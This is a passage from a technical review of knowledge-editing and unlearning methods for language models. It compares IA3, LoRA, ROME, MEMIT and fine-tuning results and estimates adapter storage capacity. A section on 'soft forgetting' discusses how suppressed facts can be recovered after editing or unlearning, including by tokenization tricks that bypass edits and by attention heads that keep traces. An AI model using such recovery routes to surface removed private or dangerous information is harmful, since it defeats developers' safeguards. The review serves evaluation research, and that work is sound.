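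IA3 has two untested alternatives to the "I am not sure" stage. One is to train gains on the old answer and reverse them with the formula 2 − l from Zhang and colleagues, which would copy the subtraction method more closely. The other needs only a single stage. Liu and colleagues already trained IA3 with an extra loss that lowers the probability of wrong answers, and for this edit its main term would be

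−log(1 − p(Meta))

Adding this to the ordinary loss for "Google" would make the old answer less likely and the new one more likely at the same time. If that worked as well as using two stages, there would be little reason to merge anything between them.

### How far the gains could move

Ngugi's learning rate is very low for IA3. Training for 50 epochs on 20 examples takes at most 1,000 steps, with one example per step. The study doesn't specify the optimiser or the schedule, but SBERT's *Training Arguments*, the settings page of a common training library, lists a default rate of 0.00005 with linear decay towards zero. Ngugi may therefore have simply used a default for training ordinary weights.

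*Adam* (2014), which introduced the most widely used optimiser of this type, shows that each step is at most roughly as large as the learning rate. An isolated large gradient can produce a step about three times as long under the usual settings, but a steady gradient moves a parameter by about one learning rate per step. A gain could therefore move by roughly

1,000 × 0.00005 = 0.05

in each stage, or about half that with linear decay. After both stages, nearly all gains should lie between 0.90 and 1.10.

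Liu and colleagues also used 1,000 steps, but at a rate of 0.003, sixty times Ngugi's. They used a different optimiser, Adafactor, with a short warm-up and a linear decay. An Adam-type optimiser on the same schedule could move a gain by about 1.5, enough to switch a neuron off or reverse it. The example in Hugging Face's IA3 guide uses a rate of 0.008, which is 160 times Ngugi's.

A limit of 5% sounds too small to change an answer, but thousands of small changes can add up. Suppose each of the 8,192 neurons in a layer pushes Google's score up or down relative to Meta's by a random amount, with a typical (root-mean-square) size of 1. Most of these pushes cancel, and their sum is typically about √8,192 ≈ 91. Now raise the gain of every neuron that favours Google by 5% and lower the gain of every neuron that favours Meta by 5%. If the pushes follow a normal distribution, their average absolute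 size is 0.8, so the total change is about

0.05 × 8,192 × 0.8 ≈ 330

which is more than three times the layer's usual net effect. Adam tends to produce this kind of pattern, because it gives every gain with a steady gradient about the same step.

The same gains typically change the sum by only 0.05 × 91 ≈ 5 for an unrelated prompt whose pushes are independent of PyTorch's, but by about 165 for a prompt whose pushes have a correlation of 0.5 with PyTorch's. These figures are only illustrative, because real neurons aren't independent and training slows as the new answer becomes likely. They do suggest that an edit made with small gains could do almost no harm to unrelated questions and still damage similar ones, such as the question about React.

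They also make the control accuracy of direct IA3 look odd, because a drop to 40% on unrelated facts would be surprisingly large if that run used the same learning rate. Either the rate was higher, the control questions were closely related to PyTorch, or the unedited model already answered them poorly.

The gains need a more precise format than bfloat16 during training. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so a gain that starts at 1 would be rounded back to 1 after every step of 0.00005. If the operator then merges the trained gains into bfloat16 weights, changes of less than about 0.2% are lost to rounding.

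Merging between the stages also means stage two doesn't start from the original model. Removing the second adapter leaves a model trained to say "I am not sure" instead of the original, which says "Meta AI". Ngugi says the old fact remains in the "frozen base model parameters", but this is true only of the weights before the first merge. Keeping both sets of gains separate would have avoided the problem.

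### Soft forgetting

Ngugi also tried six custom safety probes, prompts that challenged or tried to mislead the edited model. The model recalled the original fact in one probe after the user explicitly confirmed it, used the fact in conditional reasoning in another, and resisted a misleading prompt in a third. Ngugi concluded that the model had suppressed the fact in its default answers without losing it, and called this "soft forgetting".

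This is plausible, but the probes are weak evidence for it. If a user's message mentions Meta, the model can repeat the name from the prompt without recalling anything. A simple control would use the same wording with a false developer, such as Apple. If the model agreed with that too, the probe would be measuring how readily it agrees with users. Six prompts about one edit also can't establish when the model will resist or accept a suggestion.

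A better reason to expect soft forgetting is that the edit is algebraically reversible. Dividing by the gains, which lie between 0.90 and 1.10, restores the original model almost exactly, so any knowledge stored before the edit is still recoverable. Only gains close to zero could erase it, and the learning rate kept the gains from getting that small.

Ngugi presents latent knowledge as an advantage, because it makes the edit reversible and lets the model discuss the old fact when a user asks. That is sensible for a harmless fact, but it would be a serious weakness if the aim were to remove private data or instructions for making a weapon. Even after an ordinary correction, the model could give the outdated answer in a context the developer never tested.

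Research on unlearning has found that suppressed facts often return. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studied "superficial" edits, in which a model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but can still revert to the old one. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, selected directions in one late attention head decoded to the original answer in up to 75% of cases, but in below 11% in another head. The same analysis of unlearned models found attention heads that remained active and could help bring the information back. IA3 could have this problem too, and gains at five layers leave most of the model's attention heads unscaled.

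*The Tokens Remember* (2026) reports that how a prompt is split into tokens can bypass both edits and unlearning. Many methods locate a fact at particular subject tokens, so splitting the name in an unusual way can bypass the edit. IA3 applies its gains at every token and doesn't depend on position in the same way. But if the tokenizer split "PyTorch" the same way in all 20 training prompts, training did not optimize the gains for any other split.

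Better localisation might make an edit harder to undo. *Mechanistic Unlearning* found a stark difference in robustness between edits to components chosen by different localisation methods. Robustness is separate from immediate success, which tracing mostly failed to predict in the experiments with ROME. Ngugi's choice of layers could therefore affect whether the old answer returns, even if it did not affect the 98.5%, but only a comparison with other layers could show this.

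Other tests for suppression are stricter than asking the model again. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) measures whether forgotten information leaks into a model's answers and whether traces of it remain in the activations. It reports near-complete erasure in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so unlearning doesn't always leave a fact merely suppressed. Ngugi proposed measuring how much prompting it takes to reactivate a fact, for example by counting the prompt tokens needed, but did not do so.

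*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a retraining test. A researcher removes several independent facts, retrains the model on some of them, and checks whether the model also recovers the others. If it does, the information was still in the weights, because the retraining data didn't contain it. This test can't work with a single edit, since there is no second fact to hold back.

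### What a decisive repeat would need

No replication of the PyTorch edit is known. Ngugi's page lists no follow-up and gives metacognition circuits in language models as Ngugi's current subject. The other paper on the page used LoRA to align Swahili and English words, which isn't a factual edit. The study leaves larger models and edits of several facts to future work. Its reference list gives the wrong title and preprint number for the IA3 paper, which doesn't affect the results but is another reason to want an independent check.

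A repeat could begin with the same fact and model. These runs would separate the explanations that the original comparison combines:

| Run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Unedited Phi-3-mini | How many control questions the model answers correctly before training |
| One-stage IA3, same ten modules, 100 epochs | Whether the "I am not sure" stage helps, given equal training |
| Two-stage IA3, random modules of the same types | Whether the localisation helps |
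| Two-stage LoRA, same ten modules | Whether IA3 helps |
| Two-stage IA3, standard keys, values and feed-forward gains | Whether the edit depends on the extra sites |
| One-stage IA3 with a penalty on "Meta" | Whether suppression needs its own stage |

Each method needs its own learning-rate search, using questions that don't appear in the final test. For IA3, the range should include the 0.003 that Liu and colleagues used. The LoRA runs should learn the 20 training answers before anyone interprets their failures. Publishing the final gains would also help, because a histogram of them would show whether the edit used thousands of small changes or a few large ones.

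The test should also include versions of LoRA and IA3 trained on data that contains other facts with their original answers. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* adds known facts to its training data, and unlearning studies commonly use a "retain set" in the same way. *DualOptim+* (2026), for example, trains models to answer "I don't know" and measures the effect on information they should keep. It averages five runs with different sets of facts to forget, so its results depend less on which facts were chosen.

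The test questions should use new wordings, and the scoring should treat "Facebook" as another name for the old answer. Locality tests should cover React and other Meta software as well as unrelated facts. A few questions should depend on the edit without repeating it, such as the one about the city where PyTorch's developer is based. Researchers should also run all of these tests after stage one, since training on "I am not sure" could make the model refuse questions about other libraries even before it is trained on "Google".

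Most importantly, the repeat should test more facts. *EngramEdit* (2026) tests up to 5,000 successive edits in batches of 100 and keeps checking all earlier edits. Showing that IA3 can edit facts at all doesn't require that scale. Testing a hundred facts, each with its own adapter on a fresh copy of Phi-3-mini, would give a success rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points. A further run could put several edits into one adapter, retrain the model on half of the old answers, and check whether the other half come back.

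## LoRA and other methods measured on factual edits

Researchers have tested LoRA on thousands of factual edits, but the main comparisons all leave out IA3, so we can't tell from them how well it would do. They show that editing scores depend heavily on the training procedure, since the same method can score under 5% or over 90% depending on the order of the facts in training.

### 1,388 updates to LLaMA-7B

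Ge, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) made the most complete comparison, in *Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning*. They collected about 15,000 facts that had changed since the start of 2022, such as Oliver Blume replacing Herbert Diess as chief executive of Volkswagen, and used 1,388 of them to compare methods on LLaMA-7B. Their edits state true facts, unlike the false ones in CounterFact.

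The training examples included questions about the current office-holder and instructions to update the old name. Ge and colleagues measured reliability by having the model complete a sentence ("The current chief executive officer of Volkswagen Group is"), so even on this measure the model had to generalize somewhat beyond the training format.

Besides LoRA and full fine-tuning, the comparison included P-tuning and training only the feed-forward weights of the last five layers. P-tuning trains vectors that the model processes like extra tokens before the prompt. A small auxiliary network generates these vectors.

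| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Trained parameters | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, attention only | 43.73% | 45.03% | 46.51 | 34 million | 31 min |
| LoRA, feed-forward only | 98.78% | 96.97% | 55.69 | 46 million | 23 min |
| LoRA, both | 98.99% | 97.33% | 54.11 | 80 million | 39 min |
| P-tuning, feed-forward generator | 87.03% | 72.11% | 39.28 | 50 million | 8.5 h |
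| P-tuning, LSTM generator | 94.16% | 73.7% | 38.70 | 772 million | 11 h |
| Last five feed-forward layers | 98.2% | 96.18% | 44.45 | 676 million | 19 min |
| Full fine-tuning | 98.99% | 98.85% | 45.31 | 6.74 billion | 93 min |
| MEMIT | 84.65% | 71.75% | not given | 225 million | 136 min |

LoRA on the feed-forward layers nearly matched full fine-tuning on the first two measures and scored ten points higher on locality. It took about a second per edit, while MEMIT took nearly six. P-tuning needed 800 epochs to reach its best result, compared with ten for LoRA, and performed worse on reworded prompts.

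P-tuning's result is still encouraging for small adapters. The auxiliary network can be discarded after training, leaving 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Those 81,920 numbers were enough for 87% to 94% reliability on 1,388 facts. IA3 would have 614,400 gains in LLaMA-7B, so the number of gains alone shouldn't prevent it from making as many edits. But IA3's gains are the same for every question, while a model can attend to different parts of a learned prompt for different questions.

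Ge and colleagues measured locality by how many words the edited model's answers shared with the correct answers to questions about facts that don't change. They didn't compare the edited model's answers with the original model's, and the table has no row for the unedited model, so the locality scores are informative only for comparing methods. A score of 55.69 could mean slight damage or a lot. With feed-forward LoRA, the score ranged from 70.2 for people's native languages to 1.55 for twin cities. Ge and colleagues suggest that relations with few possible answers survive editing better, but LLaMA-7B may never have known many twin cities.

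The comparison is also rather unfair to locate-then-edit methods. Ge and colleagues used an editing library's default settings, which for ROME switch off the correction C that steers an edit away from common activation patterns. ROME is also a method for single edits, so its generalisation score of 38.76% after 1,388 edits is a poor guide to what one careful edit would achieve.

### Does LoRA need the feed-forward layers?

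Attention-only LoRA reached a reliability of 98.91% in Falcon-7B and 99.20% in Mistral-7B, about the same as feed-forward LoRA, with generalisation scores only two or three points lower. These results contradict the view that feed-forward layers store facts, although attention-only LoRA's reliability of 43.73% in another model seems to support it.

LoRA on the attention matrices also worked in LLaMA-7B when there were fewer facts. On the 96 edits in MQuAKE-T, the part of MQuAKE with real-world changes, training LoRA on all four attention matrices reached 97.56% accuracy. Training it on the value matrix alone reached 97.48%, and on the query matrix alone 71.47%. The low score on 1,388 facts is therefore probably because that model was trained too little or there were too many facts for that placement, not because attention is generally unable to hold edits.

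The LoRA result for the value matrix is only weak evidence for keeping l_v in IA3, because LoRA can mix value channels in new ways, while l_v can only rescale them.

Ge and colleagues also tested modification and injection separately, using 13 relations. LoRA on both kinds of layer was 94.99% reliable for modifications and 94.86% for injections. Training the last five feed-forward layers gave 81.51% and 58.44%, with most of the shortfall in facts about team membership. Injection could be harder for IA3 than modification, because IA3 has to build the new answer from channels the model learned for other purposes. Ngugi's edit was a modification, so it provides no evidence on this.

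### A study in which LoRA barely learned

Wang and Li (2024), in *Semantic are Beacons*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion: in their main runs, the PEFT methods learned facts less accurately than full fine-tuning. Those runs taught 100 facts at once to models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The PEFT methods they tested were LoRA, AdaLoRA (a variant that divides its rank among weight matrices by importance) and adapters, which are small trained networks inserted into the model. They cite IA3 but didn't test it.

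LoRA and AdaLoRA had very low accuracy on factual edits. LoRA's accuracy on zsRE was 19.54% in LLaMA2-7B and 22.23% in Mistral-7B. AdaLoRA's accuracy on CounterFact was 16.79% in LLaMA2-7B and 19.86% in Mistral-7B.

Wang and Li also found that failed edits often moved an answer further from the target. They averaged the model's embeddings of the tokens in each answer and defined distance as one minus the cosine similarity. When LoRA failed, the new answer was further from the target than the old one in 58% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. For example, when asked for the sister of Maria Elizabetha Jacson, BLOOMZ-1.7B answered "Maria Jacson" before training and "Anna Jacson" afterwards. The target was "Maria Theresa Jacson".

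If the old answer is already close to the target, almost any change moves it away, so it is unsurprising that the share approached 100% for some of the closest old answers. This doesn't explain why it also rose for very distant ones. Wang and Li attribute the pattern to the usual training loss, which rewards the exact target tokens and gives no credit for a similar answer. When they gave more weight to facts with very short or very long distances, LoRA's accuracy in LLaMA2-7B rose from 19.54% to 24.83%.

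The number of facts can't be the main reason Ge and colleagues got 98.78%. Wang and Li describe the accuracy scores above as coming from training on one fact at a time, which should be easier than learning 1,388 together. Their runs with 100 facts showed facts interfering with each other, which makes the single-fact scores more puzzling.

Differences between the datasets account for some of the gap. Ge and colleagues used facts about prominent offices and organisations, with more than one form of training example. zsRE has many obscure subjects and some bizarre targets, such as "male" for the species that the gene ZIC3 is specific to. Scoring also matters because zsRE has many dates and full names, and exact-match scoring gives no credit for "April 12, 1962" when the target is "April 12, 1963". However, Ge and colleagues also required exact matches.

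Undertraining is the most likely explanation for the rest. In nine of Wang and Li's ten combinations of model and dataset, the trained model did slightly better on reworded questions than on the questions it had trained on. A model that had properly learned its training questions would normally do better on those. LoRA also tends to need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both could make LoRA look less capable.

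### The order of training

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, traced many of fine-tuning's poor editing results to the order in which editing software presents the facts. The software usually trains on one fact until the model has learned it, then moves on to the next and never returns, whereas ordinary fine-tuning passes over the whole dataset several times. Switching to repeated passes, with the batch size still at one, raised AdaLoRA's reliability in Llama 3 8B from 3.8% to 90.5% on zsRE and from 8.4% to 96.3% on CounterFact.

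To see what went wrong, Yang and colleagues tracked five groups of 200 facts during training with another fine-tuning method. After fact-by-fact training, reliability was 96% for the last group but 51% for the first, because later facts had overwritten earlier ones. With repeated passes, reliability was at least 97% for every group. Ge and colleagues also used repeated passes, which fits their high scores. Training order can't explain Wang and Li's single-fact results, because there were no earlier facts to overwrite.

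Even with repeated passes, editing can weaken the model's other abilities. On CounterFact, AdaLoRA's average score on general tests such as mathematics and translation fell from 49.9 to 39.3 as its reliability rose. Larger batches reduced this damage, especially for methods that train a full matrix.

RoseLoRA, a LoRA variant that restricts which parameters can change, never exceeded 4.1% reliability in either training order, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the restriction. IA3 is also restricted, but in a different way, so a better training order might substantially improve its reliability, as it did for AdaLoRA, or might hardly help.

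Yang and colleagues then trained different modules in each layer separately. Training almost any location gave near-perfect reliability, but generalisation was best when they trained early layers, and general ability was best when they trained later ones. Their final method, LocFT-BF, usually trains only the second feed-forward matrix of a single layer. In Llama 3 8B, that matrix has 58.7 million weights, whereas IA3 would train 14,336 gains there. The table shows the results after 3,000 zsRE edits to that model.

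| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 57.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 |
| RLEdit (learned weight updates) | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 |

In Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit's reliability fell to 3.3%, while LocFT-BF's stayed at 98.9%. LocFT-BF also edited 100,000 facts in Qwen2.5-72B with 99.8% reliability and 57.6% generalisation, and the model's general ability fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

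These are impressive numbers, but the comparison favours LocFT-BF because it can revisit every fact during training, whereas most of the other methods process edits in sequence. For edits that arrive one at a time, Yang and colleagues suggest keeping all the earlier ones and retraining on the whole set. They also measured general ability instead of locality, so a model that now attributes React to Google could still score well. On CounterFact, which tests generalisation by putting irrelevant text before the prompt, LocFT-BF scored 99.7% for reliability but only 11.8% for generalisation in Qwen2.5-7B. Training with similar irrelevant text improved its generalisation considerably.

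*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) provides the best evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can work for single edits. Its method beat every specialised single-edit method on zsRE in GPT-2 XL and came second to ROME on CounterFact, taking about 1.4 seconds per edit. The training data also included facts that should stay the same, and facts similar to the edited one protected locality better than random ones. For the same reason, the training data for an IA3 edit about PyTorch should probably include unchanged facts about React.

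### Learning from one example with a limit on damage

A fairer comparison limits the damage each method may do to the model. In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a model one simple example of each desired behaviour, such as a sentence naming Renault's chief executive, then tested it on more natural text, such as a paragraph about Renault that leads up to the name. They counted only models whose loss on ordinary text stayed within a set factor of the original model's.

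When the increase in loss was limited to 0.01%, LoRA beat both full fine-tuning and MEMIT on average across Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The six tasks covered grammar and social bias as well as facts. LoRA's advantage was clearest on facts in GPT-J. Under the same limit, it raised the success rate by 11.1 points on capital cities, compared with 3.2 for full fine-tuning, and by 16.6 points on chief executives, compared with 1.9. Success required the right name to have a probability of at least 20% for a capital and 5% for a chief executive. It didn't have to be the most likely continuation, since natural text can continue in many ways.

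The ranking depends on the model and on how much its loss is allowed to rise. When GPT-J's loss could rise by at most 0.1%, full fine-tuning did slightly better than LoRA on average, gaining 11.5 points against 10.8. Full fine-tuning also did better at all three loss limits in a 170-million-parameter model with a different architecture. MEMIT's poor result came partly from the format of the data. In the largest Pythia model, its improvement on capitals rose from 2.7 to 21.0 points when Hewitt and colleagues marked which words named the subject. MEMIT also did the least harm to similar facts, perhaps because it changed so little.

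Hewitt and colleagues suggest that editing may benefit from less expressive methods, since the aim is to change a model as little as possible. This is a reasonable argument for trying IA3, which they didn't test. Their training procedure penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text, which would also suit IA3. They found that every method was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and they searched for settings separately for each combination of method, model and task.

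### Sequential edits and similar facts

Weight editors have also improved. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) describes a method that starts from the same key and value vectors as ROME. It first removes the part of the key that many subjects share, then changes the output along only two directions, trained to make the new answer more likely and the old one less likely. One of the paper's examples, which replaces Google with Apple as the developer of Chrome, closely resembles the PyTorch edit.

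The table gives results for 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, made either in batches of 100 or one at a time. Locality here is the share of similar facts the model got right before editing that it still gets right afterward.

| Method | Reliability, batches | Locality, batches | Reliability, one at a time | Locality, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUIT | 99.7% | 74.2% | 99.6% | 71.9% |
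| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 31.0% | 96.5% | 16.5% |
| MEMIT | 76.2% | 28.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-L) | 9.9% | 1.3% | 3.9% | 0.2% |

AlphaEdit's locality of 31.0% is far below the 67.9% that Fang and colleagues reported after twice as many edits. Much of the difference is probably due to the stricter test, which requires the model to generate the right answer instead of only giving it a higher probability than the wrong one.

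The last row isn't a fair test of fine-tuning, because FT-L trains only on the final token of the answer. Yang and colleagues found that its reliability stayed below 1% in either training order. Their study and Park's don't include each other's methods, so it is unclear whether well-tuned fine-tuning would match SUIT on similar facts. Neither study includes results for IA3.

Park and colleagues also checked where the side effects came from. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the shared part of the key accounted for 68% of MEMIT's change to the first edited layer's output, by squared length, compared with 81% for AlphaEdit and 2% for SUIT. This shared part is a combination of many neurons, and IA3 can't remove it from an edit in the same way because its gains scale each neuron separately. Turning down every neuron involved would also weaken the response to PyTorch itself.

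### Natural questions and free text

Many older editing scores are too high because the tests used teacher forcing. Suppose the new answer is "Oliver Blume". With teacher forcing, the test supplies "Oliver" and checks whether the model predicts "Blume" next, even if the model would have started with "Herbert". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared this with free generation, where the model writes its own answer. Every method did worse with free generation, and the weakest lost the most. Yang and colleagues used free generation, so teacher forcing didn't inflate LocFT-BF's reliability score.

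The same work introduced QAEdit, a dataset of natural questions. Guo and colleagues used it to test an editor for masked diffusion models, which fits each new fact to several partly masked versions of a statement. After editing, LLaDA-8B gave at least partly correct answers to 32.5% of the questions it had got wrong, and Dream-7B did so for 44.6%. The editor's reliability on CounterFact was at least 97.6%, which shows that completing a prepared sentence is much easier than answering a natural question.

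Training text is another practical problem, because new facts usually appear in articles, not as isolated statements. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared edits using both kinds of text in *AKEW*. On CounterFact, LoRA's accuracy in GPT-J was 86% with single statements and 18% with paragraphs containing the same facts. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 91% to 6%. Automatically splitting the paragraphs into short statements raised accuracy only slightly, to 21% in GPT-J and 10% in Mistral-7B.

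LoRA's results varied even with single statements. On real changes collected from Wikidata, it scored 91% in GPT-J and 26% in Mistral-7B. ROME scored nearly 100% in GPT-J and 24% in Mistral-7B. In-context editing, which puts the new fact and some examples into the prompt, scored over 99% in Mistral-7B with single statements and at least 73% with paragraphs. Wu and colleagues didn't include IA3 in their main comparison, but it would train on the same text as LoRA, so it could easily have the same trouble with paragraphs.

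### Consequences several steps away

Fine-tuning has done better than ROME and MEMIT on questions that combine an edited fact with others. Ge and colleagues found that, after the 96 edits in MQuAKE-T, LLaMA-7B answered 62.6% of multi-step questions correctly with LoRA and 71.0% with full fine-tuning, compared with 38.5% with ROME and 39.3% with MEMIT. LoRA took about two minutes to make the edits, while ROME and MEMIT took over two and a half hours.

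P-tuning gave 97.75% accuracy on the edits but only 14.7% on the multi-step questions. IA3 hasn't been tested on such questions, and a high reliability score would be of little use in predicting its accuracy on them.

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, offer an explanation. To answer a two-step question, a model works out the intermediate answer in its early layers, passes it to the end of the question, and uses it there in later layers. ROME edits an early layer. Suppose it has changed the developer of PyTorch, and the model is asked "Which company developed the library that fastai is built on?" The question doesn't name PyTorch, and by the time the model has identified it, the computation may already have passed the edited layer, in which case the model still gives the old developer. With editors that change only late layers, the model may have used the old fact before reaching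 the edit.

CaKE trains on tasks that require the new fact at different points in the computation. For instance, the training text might assign countries to pages of an imaginary book and ask which page has a certain person's country of citizenship. The table shows accuracy on individual facts and on multi-step questions in the counterfactual part of MQuAKE.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, facts | Llama 3 8B, multi-step | Qwen2.5-7B, facts | Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step |
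|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% | 75.4% | 10.7% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% | 82.6% | 11.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1% | 10.1% | 73.8% | 12.6% |
| LoRA | 66.0% | 27.6% | 35.1% | 24.9% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% | 90.6% | 61.4% |

CaKE uses LoRA on all layers, so the last two rows differ mainly in their training data. CaKE's data more than doubled LoRA's multi-step accuracy in both models, a larger effect than most changes of editing method have had. Accuracy was also higher in a larger model, Llama 3 70B, where plain LoRA reached 53.2% on multi-step questions and CaKE 65.4%. IA3 could use the same training data, since none of it depends on LoRA. IA3's rescaling vectors also act in every layer and at every token, so in principle they could apply an edit wherever it is needed, but no experiment has tested this.

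Rank-one edits may also disturb the relations between facts. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained small models on an invented world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, and the models' representations took on the same ring shape. Editing one fact with ROME distorted the ring, sometimes completely, and the damage grew with the distance between the old answer and the new one. The models then did worse at recalling and combining other facts. Llama and Mamba models showed similar distortions in how they represented the days of the week. An IA3 edit could cause this too, since it rescales activations for every entity.

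Results for other kinds of consequence are less consistent. Park and colleagues found that SUIT matched or outperformed other weight editors on RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues. Reversed questions, such as which libraries Google has developed, remain very hard for models that generate text from left to right. Guo and colleagues report that published editors for such models gain less than three percentage points on these questions, while their own editor, which installs the reverse association as a separate part of the edit, raised the score from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B.

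### IA3 beside the alternatives

Most direct comparisons of IA3 and LoRA use tasks other than factual editing. In *RoSA* (2024), IA3 did worse than LoRA on mathematics problems, database queries and a dataset about video games, which *RoSA* attributes to IA3's small number of parameters. IA3 was competitive on RAFT, where each task has only a few examples. A single edit resembles a RAFT task in the amount of data, while thousands of edits are more like the larger tasks. The only comparison on a factual edit is in *Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs*, where neither method produced the new answer in its direct run.

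*CounterMoral* (2026), a benchmark for editing moral judgements, includes LoRA as a baseline partly because users can swap its adapters without changing the original weights, as they can with IA3's vectors. In-context editing also leaves the weights unchanged, and removing the added text restores the old behaviour. ROME changes the weights directly, so undoing it requires a record of the change or a copy of the original matrix.

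The table compares the methods, with parameter counts for LLaMA-7B. The feed-forward LoRA that Ge and colleagues used on that model trains 75 times as many parameters as IA3 would.

| | IA3 | LoRA | Prompt methods | Rank-one editing (ROME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 614,400 | 46 million at rank 32 on feed-forward layers | 81,920 numbers kept after P-tuning; none for in-context editing | 15,104 numbers describe each edit |
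| Input selectivity | Same gains for every input; untested on similar facts | Up to 32 trained input directions per matrix | Attention to the prompt varies with the question | One input direction per edit, computed from the subject |
| Evidence on single edits | One fact in Phi-3-mini, 98.5% on training prompts; untested on new wordings | 14–22% on zsRE (Wang and Li) | P-tuning and in-context editing not compared with IA3 | Best on CounterFact in GPT-2 XL (*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*) |
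| Evidence on many edits | Untested | 98.78% reliability on 1,388 facts (Ge and colleagues) | 87–94% reliability on the same facts with P-tuning | 38.76% generalisation on the same facts |
| Reversibility | Exact by design if the gains stay separate; untested after merging | Exact if the adapter stays separate | Exact on removing the prompt | Needs the stored change or original matrix |

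## Measurements of storage capacity and forgetting

Nobody has trained IA3 on a large set of edits, so estimates of how many facts it could hold must come from measurements of other adapters. The evidence on forgetting is more direct because one experiment used IA3 itself, though to teach the model whole kinds of text instead of single facts.

### Counting the bits in an adapter

When a model learns real text, it partly memorizes the text and partly gets better at guessing it, and the two are hard to tell apart. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) avoided this problem by training adapters on random text, which a model can learn only by memorizing. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so each token carries 11 bits (2,048 = 2¹¹) and each sequence carries 704 bits.

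A model that gives a sequence x the probability p(x) can encode it in −log₂ p(x) bits. The number of stored bits is therefore

m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

For example, if the trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, it can encode the sequence in 64 bits, so the adapter has stored the other 640. Tan and colleagues added up m(x) over the training sequences and used increasingly large training sets until the total levelled off. A LoRA adapter with 197,000 parameters stored 620,000 bits when the training set contained 1.4 million bits, and only 653,000 when it contained 5.8 million. The trained models saved almost no bits on new random sequences, so the stored bits came from the training data.

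The table gives the results for a model with 2.2 million parameters, which was small enough to train for 256,000 steps.

| Method | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, feed-forward only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
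| LoRA, attention only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Feed-forward LoRA stored about 50% more per parameter than attention LoRA of nearly the same size. In the pretrained model Qwen2.5-0.5B, it stored more than four times as much (2.27 against 0.53 bits per parameter). Tan and colleagues suggest this is because a feed-forward update changes the model's state at a token directly, while an attention update works through averages over earlier tokens. If the same holds for gains, this would favor IA3, since 57% of its gains in Phi-3-mini are on feed-forward neurons.

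Prompt tuning, a simpler relative of P-tuning, stored about 6,900 bits in total with its 36,480 trained parameters, while a rank-1 LoRA adapter with a third as many stored about 29,000. The number of trained parameters is therefore not enough to predict how much a method can store.

Storage capacity also depends on the frozen model. On a network with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's output scores were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number that multiplied all the scores raised storage to 3.23 bits per parameter, although that number itself holds almost no information.

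### How many facts could IA3 hold?

Tan and colleagues didn't measure IA3, either in their main experiments or in the appendices. The best one can do is to borrow their figures for other methods. Suppose a fact takes 11 bits, enough to pick one answer out of 2,048. IA3 has 458,752 gains in Phi-3-mini, so at 2 bits per gain it could hold

458,752 × 2 / 11 ≈ 83,000 facts

and at prompt tuning's 0.19 bits about 7,900.

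One earlier result closely fits the lower figure of 0.19 bits per number. In the comparison by Ge and colleagues, P-tuning stored 81,920 numbers and learned 87–94% of 1,388 facts. At that rate, those numbers would hold about 15,600 bits, or 11 per fact. The match is probably a coincidence, because the models differ and nobody knows how many bits those facts needed.

Neither estimate is a forecast, because a gain can only rescale what a channel already does and so might store less than 0.19 bits. The training was also far longer than any edit would be, at 256,000 steps of 512 sequences each. Most importantly, the random-text experiment let the adapter change the model's other answers freely, whereas an edit has to preserve them. Preserving them could quickly use up the capacity implied by the bit count, as the earlier estimate of 149 exactly preserved positions shows, although exact preservation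 is much stricter than locality requires.

The estimates are good enough to rule out a lack of storage capacity as the reason direct IA3 training never produced "Google". Raising the probability of "Google" from 0.001 to 0.9 takes log₂ 900, or about 10 bits. Even at 0.19 bits per gain, about 50 gains could store that, and Ngugi's adapter had at least 58,000.

A second experiment by Tan and colleagues is closer to factual editing and suggests that repetition matters more than capacity. They planted made-up facts, such as a two-digit code for a fictitious user, in the training data of a LoRA adapter with 2.2 million parameters, and trained it for three passes over the data. The adapter retained 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in two-digit codes that appeared four times in the data. For eight-digit identifiers, it retained only 4.5 of 26.4 bits if they appeared once, but 23.8 if they appeared 16 times.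 All 36 identifiers contained about 950 bits in total, a tiny fraction of what the adapter could hold.

### LoRA as a store for facts

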